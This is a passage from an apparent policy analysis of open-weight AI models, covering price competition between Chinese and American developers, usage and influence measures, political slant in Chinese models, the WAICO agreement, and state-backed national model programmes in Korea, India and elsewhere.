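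But cheap models also reduce the income of the Chinese companies that train them. Shares in Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba fell after Kimi K3 came out. A government that used open weights to undercut foreign rivals would have to make up its own developers' lost income or let some of them fail.

### From free weights to thinner margins

Publishing weights lets other companies sell the same model. MiniMax released its small open model M3.1 Flash on 19 October 2026, and four days later *MiniMax M3.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five sellers. MiniMax and three others charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, while InferenceNet charged $0.10 and $0.55 for a compressed version. Customers can also buy Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same standard price, $8 and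 $40, for all of them.

Competition among hosts should push prices towards the cost of computing. In October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its own models efficiently. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, cite estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of up to 90% with it. They expect hosts to adopt the software quickly and either cut prices or keep the savings. Hosts have less reason to cut prices while chips are scarce.

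Closed developers then have to lower their prices or lose customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a 20% price cut from the previous version. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Assuming for simplicity that all of this spending went on serving customers, a 20% price cut would reduce what remains for research and everything else from $52 to $32 for every $100 of sales at the old price. Anthropic would need about 63% more usage to get the $52 back.

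Lower margins don't immediately stop a developer from training its next model, because investors can pay for it. To stop the training, undercutting would have to drive away investors as well as customers. Anthropic, for example, had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its stock market listing raised another $81 billion.

### List prices at the end of 2026

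Consider a job that takes 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens.

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8.00 / $40.00 | $120.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Open | $2.00 / $6.00 | $26.00 |
| Qwen4-Max | Closed | $1.50 / $4.50 | $19.50 |
| MiniMax M4 | Promised, not yet published | $0.80 / $3.10 | $11.10 |

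The American model costs 4.6 times as much as Alibaba's open one. Openness explains only part of that gap, because Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max is even cheaper. Chinese companies compete hard with one another on price whether or not they publish weights, although free alternatives may be one reason Alibaba can't charge more.

These models are near the top of their companies' ranges, but they aren't equally good. MiniMax itself acknowledges a gap between M4 and the leading closed models from abroad, Paul (2026) reports in *MiniMax unveils M4, claiming multimodal frontier-level AI built for constrained hardware*. M4 also used about twice the median number of output tokens for models above the cheapest price class, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* page. Doubling the output in the example raises M4's cost to $14.20.

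A small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price. Choosing Qwen3.8-Max saves $94 on this job. If a failed job costs a company $1,000 in staff time, the saving disappears once the cheaper model fails about nine more jobs in every hundred than the more expensive one. Companies that use AI for valuable work may therefore keep paying for the best model, while those with simple, high-volume tasks may switch to the cheaper one.

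Broader comparisons give very different ratios. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports savings of up to 50 times, while the investment research site MacroMicro says Chinese open models cost a third to a fifth as much as comparable American ones. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on the marketplace OpenRouter, found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open ones, a ratio that has not measurably changed since 2023. It should have shrunk if open models were pushing closed models' prices down towards their own, but the sample mixes models of very different ability, so it is weak evidence either way.

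Individual price ratios also go out of date quickly. In August, *How Chinese Open-Weight Models Became Cheaper and Overtook US Closed Models* (Wondrasek, 2026) put GPT-5.5 at about 12 times DeepSeek's price. DeepSeek raised its prices that month by enough to shrink a twelvefold gap to less than threefold at peak hours.

### Whether closed developers lost money

OpenAI and Anthropic grew extremely fast in 2026 despite competition from free open-weight models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August.

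Anthropic's growth then slowed. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have risen by about $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion, assuming customers had bought just as much at the higher prices. Anthropic's closed rivals also compete on price, so open-weight models may not account for the whole reduction.

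Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% over the same period, mainly because it bought $5 billion of computing at short notice, which costs more than long-term contracts. It would have had little reason to pay extra for quick access to computing if it were losing its customers to free models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown largely to unpopular Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

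The evidence of pressure on OpenAI is more direct. JRJ's *67亿美元 vs 115亿美元！OpenAI被Anthropic反超* (2026), relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that cheap Chinese models put pressure on both companies and that OpenAI cut prices on its two newest models in response. Its revenue had grown only 18% in the second quarter. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) reports that growth recovered to 50% in the third quarter, then stalled in October and November.

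By the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly 20% below its internal expectations. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that attributes this at least partly to GPT-6.2's poor reception. One early tester preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming. Competition from closed models therefore explains the stall better than competition from open ones.

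Open models have a large share of usage but a smaller share of revenue. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) reports that in July, Chinese models handled more than four times as many tokens on OpenRouter as American ones. At a fifth of the price, four times the volume still brings in less revenue. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, which many large businesses can't. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deep into their software processes, and that open models don't replace this integration.

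Without open competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably charge higher prices, though nobody can observe what they would have earned. Still, the predicted damage to their ability to fund new models had not appeared by December 2026. Smaller developers without a popular product are more exposed to that damage.

### Did China intend the damage?

The official Chinese plans and Xi's July speech present openness as a way to spread technology at home and share it abroad. None lists cutting American AI companies' revenue as an aim. Chinese companies' statements are similar. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang said DeepSeek had not meant to start a price war and had set its prices slightly above cost. MiniMax presents M4 as an answer to limited computing power.

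The claim of a deliberate campaign comes from outside commentators. TechInsights' *Invert the American Model* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy to "dynamite" OpenAI and Anthropic, and MacroMicro calls open release a deliberate effort to commoditise models and earn money elsewhere. Both may be right about the effect, but Chinese companies would offer much the same low prices and free weights if they were only competing for users.

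Others are more careful about motive. Webster writes that if Beijing wants to retaliate for chip controls, open models challenge the American companies' high prices. bturtel says the harm to American developers is real "whether intentional or not". Anthropic accuses the Chinese state of backing large-scale distillation of American models but considers the open weights themselves "far less relevant". Anthropic has reason to avoid sounding protectionist, so its restraint isn't strong evidence that no such campaign exists.

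Chinese companies' actions in 2026 are hard to reconcile with a coordinated campaign to deprive American laboratories of revenue. Z.ai and DeepSeek raised prices, Moonshot asked American cloud companies for a share of their revenue, and Alibaba kept its next flagship model closed. A government running such a campaign would have wanted low prices and open models. Officials would be unlikely to announce such a plan, so their silence proves little, but the simplest explanation is that the companies are competing commercially and Beijing welcomes the effect on American laboratories.

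### America promotes its own open models

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards for business and research. The plan directs agencies to improve access to computing for start-ups and academics and to help small businesses adopt open models. It lets developers decide whether to publish their models and does not pay them to do so, so the state's direct reward for openness is small, as it is in China.

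OpenAI published gpt-oss two weeks later, and more American releases followed in 2026. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, made its debut in July with an open-weight model that customers can adapt. By October Nvidia had updated its mid-sized Nemotron model and published most of the training data with it, and the start-up Reflection had released Beam 1.0. Brand and Lambert rate Beam as the strongest American open model under a permissive licence. Amazon released Ergo in December.

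Chinese releases gave American companies an argument for openness. After Kimi K3 appeared, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). OpenAI's signature was surprising because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that same week that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models.

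Anthropic didn't sign. The Next Web quotes a critic who thinks this was because open weights compete with its business strategy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He called instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

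Meta made the competitive argument most directly. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted American ones to become the best in the world. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that he also asked for fewer barriers to distillation and data use. The industry letter had also defended distillation, which surprised Willison.

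Chinese and American developers also build on each other's open models. Many Chinese laboratories started from Llama, and Nvidia's training methods for Nemotron have long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models, so it is unclear how new American restrictions on DeepSeek will affect Nemotron. Each release gives developers in the other country something to learn from and makes it easier for them to argue that a similar model would have come out anyway.

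There is much better evidence that Chinese releases prompt American ones than the reverse. Alibaba seems to have released Qwen3.8's weights in response to Moonshot, another Chinese company. If American developers stopped publishing weights, competition among Chinese developers might be enough to keep them publishing theirs.

### The risk to the country that publishes

A government that releases an open model to undercut foreign companies also gives that model to attackers at home. In the decision rule's illustrative numbers, the expected harm is 500 and the developer bears 10 of it. If a fifth of the harm fell inside the developer's country, its government would have to weigh 100. The benefit of undercutting is limited to what rivals can lose, while the harm could keep growing as models become more capable. Governments therefore have a stronger reason than companies to stop a dangerous release,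 though they have to recognise the danger in time.

This restraint is probably stronger for biology than for hacking. A government might believe that its own networks are better defended than its rival's, or that most attackers will aim abroad, but it can't expect a pandemic to stay in another country. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing a defence would take years. He thinks limited cooperation with China on this risk may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

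Developers can compete on price without releasing weights. MiniMax began selling M4 at a low price while it withheld the weights pending safety tests, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* page, and Alibaba also set a low price for its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without promising to release the weights. Unlike a downloadable model, a cheap closed service can't reach customers who refuse to send data to China, but it still puts pressure on American prices and lets the developer watch for misuse.

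## Open models as a source of influence abroad

Foreign companies can build an open Chinese model into their own products and run it on their own machines, whereas they can only rent a closed one. If they came to depend on the open model, China would gain influence, and its government would have a reason to reward open release, which would raise S in the decision rule. This incentive would favour publishing a dangerous model only if the influence depended on opening the most capable models.

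### How widely people use Chinese open models

Downloads are the most quoted measure. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and the American ones 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

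China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports later Hugging Face data showing about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 up to August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba's figure of 3 billion includes downloads from other sites. Fortune (2026) describes the 3 billion as six months of downloads, but China Daily describes it as an all-time total, and China Daily's description fits Hugging Face's numbers better.

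Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model once an hour adds 8,760 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves 50,000 employees from its own copy adds one. Small models therefore dominate the totals. According to theCUBE Research, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads of models whose size is known, and models with more than 100 billion account for about 1%.

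Derived models are better evidence of commitment because someone had to work on them. In August, Hugging Face held 151,448 models derived from Qwen, and developers had been adding 180 to 210 a day since January, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. But many of these models have few users, and companies have little reason to publish the versions they tune for themselves.

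OpenRouter's token counts measure actual use more closely. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 210 trillion tokens for the week to 22 November. Six of the nine busiest models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones handled 19 trillion. The other 80 trillion went to models outside the top nine, so the ratio across all models could be quite different. OpenRouter doesn't count requests sent directly to a developer or cloud company, or use of models that people run on their own machines. Its customers can compare prices easily, which favours cheap models.

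Chinese and other open models look less dominant when measured by spending. The software company Vercel runs a similar routing service. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) found that open-weight models handled 29% of the service's tokens in June but received under 4% of the spending. Vercel reports that in July they handled 36% of tokens and received nearly 9% of spending.

American companies are among the heaviest users on these marketplaces. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) takes its 60% figure from Bloomberg. Cheng names DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens as companies that have adopted Chinese AI. But *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found in August that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large businesses. PwC's chief AI engineer told Kulp that clients often asked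 about them but weren't yet using them at scale.

Consumer use depends heavily on access. Microsoft (2026) found that DeepSeek's adoption was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and that it was growing in Africa, helped by promotion and partnerships with companies such as Huawei. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba (ClickOrlando, 2026). DeepSeek was often most common where it was the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones, though a phone maker could preinstall a closed chatbot just as easily.

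Global totals also include use inside China. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the language models researchers used. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family, 22% used Qwen. In Dunivin's adjusted estimates, 37.1% of such papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. If downloads follow a similar pattern, the global totals overstate China's reach abroad.

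### From use to influence

An engineer who spends a year tuning Qwen learns how it behaves and which software works with it, and may choose it again for the next project. Chinese companies have encouraged this reuse. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* describes how Alibaba and Z.ai built engineering systems and interfaces around their open-weight models in 2025. Some foreign users may later rent computing from Alibaba Cloud, although they can also rent it from a company in their own country.

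Widespread use can also turn one company's conventions into a standard. The US government hopes American open models will set standards this way. So far, Chinese developers have mostly adapted to American standards. DeepSeek's API, for example, accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so software written for OpenAI's models needs few changes to work with DeepSeek's.

Dependence on future versions is a more serious concern for a foreign company. Its copy of the weights will keep working, but competitors will soon have something better. If the developer closes the next model or tightens the licence, as Alibaba did in 2026, the company has to accept the new terms, keep an ageing model or move to another supplier.

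### DeepSeek's code for Huawei chips

On 2 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend processors, as part of its DeepInfer software. DeepSeek had already used the code to serve large numbers of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash users, according to Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026).

Besides the weights, running a model cheaply requires software that divides the work among many chips, moves data between them and keeps each one busy. Engineers have to redo much of this software for each type of chip. A company that wants to run a DeepSeek model on Huawei's Ascend chips can now start from tested code. This makes Huawei's servers a more practical purchase, and more sales would give Huawei money and experience for its next chips. Developers can also tell chipmakers about problems they find in daily use.

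DeepSeek reported a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token and a speed of 137.9 tokens per second for each reply, with inputs averaging 98,400 tokens. Much of this speed came from caching, because the system had already processed 97.2% of the input and could reuse the results. DeepSeek did not publish all of its software for caching or for balancing work across machines, so other companies may not match its speeds.

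Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, told *Science and Technology Daily* that Chinese chips can now compete for mainstream business, even though no single one yet matches the best foreign chips. Zhong added that moving everyday work onto Chinese chips would free more advanced ones for developing the next frontier models. Open release could therefore indirectly help a Chinese developer train a more dangerous model.

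For now, most of the benefit is within China. While Chinese AI chips are scarce, each one that Huawei exports leaves one fewer for Chinese developers. Open weights can run on Nvidia's processors, so a popular Chinese model may also increase demand for American chips.

### Political slant and retraining

Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models to comply. A Chinese model may refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown or may repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan. This behavior persists when others download the weights and build products on them, so a student using a homework app may encounter it without knowing which model the app runs on.

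Further training can remove at least some of the slant. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Can Rager and colleagues later tested a 70-billion-parameter version and found that it resisted censorship, but a compressed copy again gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The retraining seems to have suppressed the slant without fully erasing it. This evidence comes from one model, but many people compress models to run them on their own hardware.

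Most companies won't attempt such retraining. A retailer that tunes Qwen to answer questions about deliveries has no reason to check how it answers questions about Taiwan, so the slant probably survives in many derived models. The slant matters little in a model that writes code or sorts invoices, but more in one that teaches history or summarises the news. Open weights at least let users try to remove it, whereas users of a closed Chinese model would have to accept it.

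### How easily users can leave

Open weights protect users from the harshest kind of lock-in, since no supplier can switch off a downloaded model. Users can also replace the model, often quickly. 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026 and expected to save millions of dollars within months. A company that can switch this easily could also leave DeepSeek. Vercel found "no loyalty to specific labs" among users of open models, and its customers with the most traffic spread their work across more than 30 models on average.

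Meta's Llama, once the most popular family of open models, shows how long different users take to stop using a model family. The figures in the table come from Lambert and Brand and from Dunivin.

| Measure | Llama's earlier share | Llama's later share |
|---|---|---|
| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter | 37.4% (January 2025) | 0% (August 2025) |
| New derived models on Hugging Face | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) |
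| Scientific papers using a single model family | 12.0% (2025) | 8.6% (first half of 2026) |

The zero means only that no Llama model was among the ten most used open models that month, because OpenRouter's data cover only the top ten. Still, Llama fell out of the top ten within seven months. People who fine-tune models or use them in research switched more slowly, and Llama gained another 152 million downloads between September 2025 and March 2026. Old models can stay in use for years. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) notes that by August, no model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded on Hugging Face.

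The cost of switching helps explain the difference. Suppose a company would have to spend $100,000 to retune and retest its product with a new model. It would recover that in two months if the new model saved $50,000 a month, but in 20 months if it saved $5,000. A better model would probably appear within those 20 months, so the company might not switch. Lock-in is therefore likely to be strongest among small users with heavily customised models, who give China less influence than large users would.

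Individual Chinese developers can lose their position as fast as Meta did. DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, while the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi rose from zero to 27.2% with a model released in December. However, Chinese models together held over 70% of that traffic in January. Users could easily leave any one company, but they still chose Chinese models because most of the best open models were Chinese.

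Better American open models could end that position. One sign is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, six months after its release, had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age. Chinese influence through open models therefore depends more on continuing to publish competitive models than on locking in users of old ones. That gives Chinese developers a reason to keep releasing models as rivals improve.

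### China's diplomatic offer

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Belarus and Venezuela. Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

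The ceremony establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation took place just before the World AI Conference, where Xi offered training and cooperation centres to developing countries. The Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists a plan for cooperation and development and another for ethical governance among the conference's results. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts a Chinese-led approach based on open source and development with an American one centred on export controls. Open models make that contrast more persuasive because a government can download one without permission from the United States or China.

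Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, the foreign countries where Microsoft found DeepSeek most widely used, have signed the agreement. Microsoft published its findings six months before the agreement, so the agreement can't explain that use. American services face restrictions in these countries, or the countries themselves limit foreign technology, so Chinese services face less competition there.

WAICO could matter more for technical standards. If it recommends tests or formats that suit Chinese models, members that already run those models could easily adopt the recommendations. But a new organisation with such varied members may take years to agree on any, and members can still buy American technology.

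### Whether influence requires the most dangerous models

Most adoption comes from models far below the frontier. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, had about as many downloads as all the models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Several of those companies are known for much larger and more capable models. On OpenRouter, the model with the most traffic in November was from DeepSeek's lighter Flash series. The code for Huawei's chips was also shown to work on a Flash model.

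Flagship models still attract attention and new users. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, its daily tokens on Vercel's service grew about 27-fold in the first full week, according to the company's head of agent infrastructure. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who want an open model tend to pick the best one. A Chinese developer that withheld its best model could lose users to a rival that released its own.

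But these users compare open models with other open models. Suppose the best Chinese open model scores 80 on some test of general ability and the best American one scores 70. If a Chinese developer withheld a new model that scores 90, China would still have the best open model. If an American company then published a model that scored 85, China would start to lose users by withholding its own. The pressure to release a dangerous model openly to gain influence therefore depends largely on what foreign rivals publish, and it would grow if American open models caught up.

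General ability also differs from dangerous ability. A foreign hospital or school doesn't need a model to be able to break into well-protected networks. A developer that could remove such skills while keeping the rest would lose little influence, though useful and dangerous programming skills are hard to separate.

Chinese state media already present restraint in releasing models as compatible with openness. An article in the state-run *Global Times*, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), quotes a Beijing academic who calls stricter release rules a sign of Chinese companies' responsibility and "not an abandonment of open sourcing". China could lose goodwill if criminals used a Chinese open model to attack a hospital in a country it was courting.

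A dangerous model would bring China the most influence in countries that can't get an equivalent from American companies, perhaps because of export controls. Their governments might want to use such a model to find flaws in their own networks. China could supply them without publishing the weights, through a hosted service or a private agreement. This would give it more leverage, because it could threaten to cut off access to a service but couldn't take back weights that had been publicly downloaded.

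## National AI programmes and their chosen developers

A country that relies on another's AI models can lose access to the next version if the supplier closes it or changes the licence. Many governments therefore pay for sovereign AI, meaning models and computing that don't depend on foreign suppliers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted 184 state-backed projects in 67 countries in June 2026 (cited in 김, 2026, *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전*). Only 21 were training a model from scratch, but that was more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

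A government that picks a developer and pays for its computing can also ask it to publish the weights. A small developer may have no other way to pay for training, so S, the state's reward in the decision rule, could be larger in a national programme than it seems to be in China.

### Why a middle-sized country pays for open models

South Korea came to depend on Chinese models without many of its companies noticing. A Hanyang University study counted 1,845 new language models that Korean accounts posted on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were based on Chinese models, up from 1.2% in 2023. Yet none of the 102 small and mid-sized companies the study surveyed reported using a Chinese AI service (김, 2026, *중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*).

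Some Chinese licences now exclude Korea. Baidu's terms for Ernie 5.5 Flash Base, published in November, exclude Korea, the EU and the UK, and they also cover derived models and their outputs. Later that month Baidu released a related model under Apache 2.0, without the restriction. Kim Hyun-joo of Korea's AI and software industry association said the main problem is unpredictability, because one company's terms can change from model to model within weeks. Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had warned in July that Chinese developers might close their models once openness had served its purpose.

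A closed Korean service would be just as independent of China and the United States as an open one, so governments must have other reasons for wanting open models. Korea's science ministry wants other companies to build products on the models it pays for. Another argument is that taxpayers should, in fairness, be able to use and inspect what they have funded. Local languages are another reason, because a global developer earns little from the smaller ones. The Indian start-up Soket AI trained its model on 22 languages used in India and about 20 from other developing countries, including Burmese and Sinhala. Speakers of those languages can improve the model themselves if they have the weights.

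Releasing a model's weights also helps a late entrant get noticed. Soket has about 20 employees, and private investors told its chief executive that the company was in the wrong field. Few foreign customers would pay for an unknown company's closed model, but some may try a free one.

Most of these aims only require people inside the country to have the weights. The models in the second round of Korea's contest have 250 to 750 billion parameters, which Kim Hyun-joo says would be a burden for small companies to run on their own servers. Many of these companies would have to use a hosting provider anyway, and the government could license the weights to Korean hosts without putting them on Hugging Face.

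### South Korea's contest

Korea's science ministry opened its contest for a national model in June 2025. It asked teams for a model with at least 95% of the performance of the best models released anywhere in the previous six months. AI Matters' *South Korea Launches Ambitious Project to Build Homegrown AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT* reports that the teams were to release their models as open source.

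The ministry chose five teams that August and gave them high marks for proposing open-source policies that let other companies use the models commercially, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. One of them, LG AI Research, promised to publish a model that would at least match the world's best, the newspaper reported in *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*.

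The support is mostly computing power. Three of the original teams were to receive 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors or 1,024 of the older H100s. Each of the five teams also got 2.8 billion won (about $2 million) to build its own training data and a share of the data that the ministry bought for all of them. By the second half of 2026, the ministry was offering each remaining team about 1,000 B200s.

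LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remain after two rounds. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry eliminated another start-up, Motif Technologies, in August, although its Motif 3 had the best score on the Artificial Analysis index of any model from outside the United States and China. Motif objected, and the ministry published the full scores. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) explains how the judges awarded them.

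| Part of the second-round score | Points |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 |
| Korean benchmark covering seven fields, one of them safety | 15 |
| Experts' view of strategy and technology | 10 |
| Experts' view of results and plans | 10 |
| Experts' view of impact and contribution | 15 |
| Trial by 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 |
| Trial by 185 members of the public | 10 |

### What the scoring rewards

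If the seven fields of the Korean benchmark count equally, safety is worth about two of the contest's 100 points. A team could gain as much by raising its score on the Artificial Analysis index by nine points, since each index point is worth roughly a quarter of a contest point. Agent tasks, programming and scientific reasoning make up 82% of that index. These skills are useful to a Korean manufacturer, but they overlap with what an attacker would want from a model. The contest therefore rewards teams for improving general abilities that may bring dangerous ones with them.

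The safety field may not measure danger either, since many safety tests only check for refusals, which don't reliably survive an open release.

A team that withheld its model could also lose points. LG finished with 69.0 and Motif with 65.8. If LG had kept its weights private and the experts had deducted four of the 15 points for impact and contribution, Motif would have advanced in its place. The experts might not have done so, but a team that had promised an open model would have to consider the possibility, and elimination means losing its free processors.

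Lee Seung-hyun (2026), in a ZDNet Korea column on the Motif dispute, argues that any outside benchmark becomes a target once a government attaches points to it. Motif had bought datasets related to the Artificial Analysis index. The company said it had not trained its model specifically to raise the score, and nobody established any wrongdoing. Lee blames the incentive and thinks every team would have concentrated on the index if it alone had decided the result. The same reasoning suggests that governments could get teams to work on tests for dangerous abilities by attaching points to those too.

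The contest takes some account of risk, and the ministry said that LG's model rated highly for reliability and risk management. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026) describes how Korea's public AI Safety Institute tests Korean and foreign models for capabilities relevant to cybersecurity and national security, and for agents acting on their own. But the second-round scoring gave no points for passing the institute's tests, and a team had little to gain from paying for similar tests itself.

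### India, Switzerland, the Emirates and France

India approved its national AI mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years. By August 2026 it had chosen 20 model projects from 506 applications, and it offers them shared access to more than 45,000 processors. The government is providing $21 million of a $27 million funding round for Soket, one of the chosen developers. That $21 million consists of $17.6 million in computing (1,536 H100s for a year), $1.8 million in data storage and $1.6 million in cash.

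In 2025 the government announced that Soket would build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, according to Telangana Today (2025). The minister responsible, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that Soket and two other new teams must be among the world's top five in whichever sector they chose. With the government's support, Soket built Eka-1, which has 26.3 billion parameters, and published its weights in early December 2026. Soket plans to reach 120 billion parameters early in 2027 and more than a trillion later that year, if it can raise the money.

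The Indian government will convert 60% of its support into shares in Soket and treat the rest as a grant. As a shareholder, it would benefit if the company earned more from a closed model, so its financial interest could eventually conflict with the promise of openness.

Switzerland has less reason to keep a model closed. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released its weights, training data and methods in September 2025. The universities had no paid chatbot to protect, so the profit from keeping the model closed was close to zero. Publishing the training data also lets outsiders check it for hazardous material, which they can't do with most open-weight models.

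In the United Arab Emirates, a research institute belonging to the Abu Dhabi government published the first Falcon model in 2023 and a version with 180 billion parameters that September. The larger version's licence required companies to get permission before selling access to it. MBZUAI, a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Think in 2025. K2 Think is built on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2 despite the similar name.

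France relies on a private company, Mistral. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, holds shares in Mistral, but the largest investment in the company's €1.7 billion funding round of September 2025 came from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip equipment. Mistral decides for itself which models to release with open weights.

| Developer | Main public support | Model and parameters | What the developer published |
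|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom (South Korea) | Processors and data, through a contest | A.X K2, 688 billion | Contest calls for an open model |
| Soket AI (India) | $21 million, mostly computing | Eka-1, 26.3 billion | Weights |
| ETH Zurich and EPFL (Switzerland) | Public universities and supercomputer | Apertus, 70 billion | Weights, data and methods under Apache 2.0 |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Government research institute | Falcon 180B, 180 billion | Weights under its own licence |
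| Mistral (France) | State bank is a minority investor | Mistral Large 3, 675 billion | Weights under Apache 2.0 |

Canada is also investing through shares, and announced in October that it would put up to C$1.6 billion into the developer Cohere.

### Whether a chosen developer may withhold its weights

The published accounts of the Korean and Indian programmes mention no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. The programmes' contracts may contain one, or officials might agree to a delay if a team reported an alarming test result. But a developer that has promised an open model would need the ministry's permission to break that promise, and the ministry wants to show results.

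The Swiss and French developers have more freedom. The French state does not require Mistral to release any particular model, and a university can decide not to publish. But neither developer has much commercial reason to pay for tests of dangerous abilities, and a safety framework helps only if the developer runs the tests it describes.

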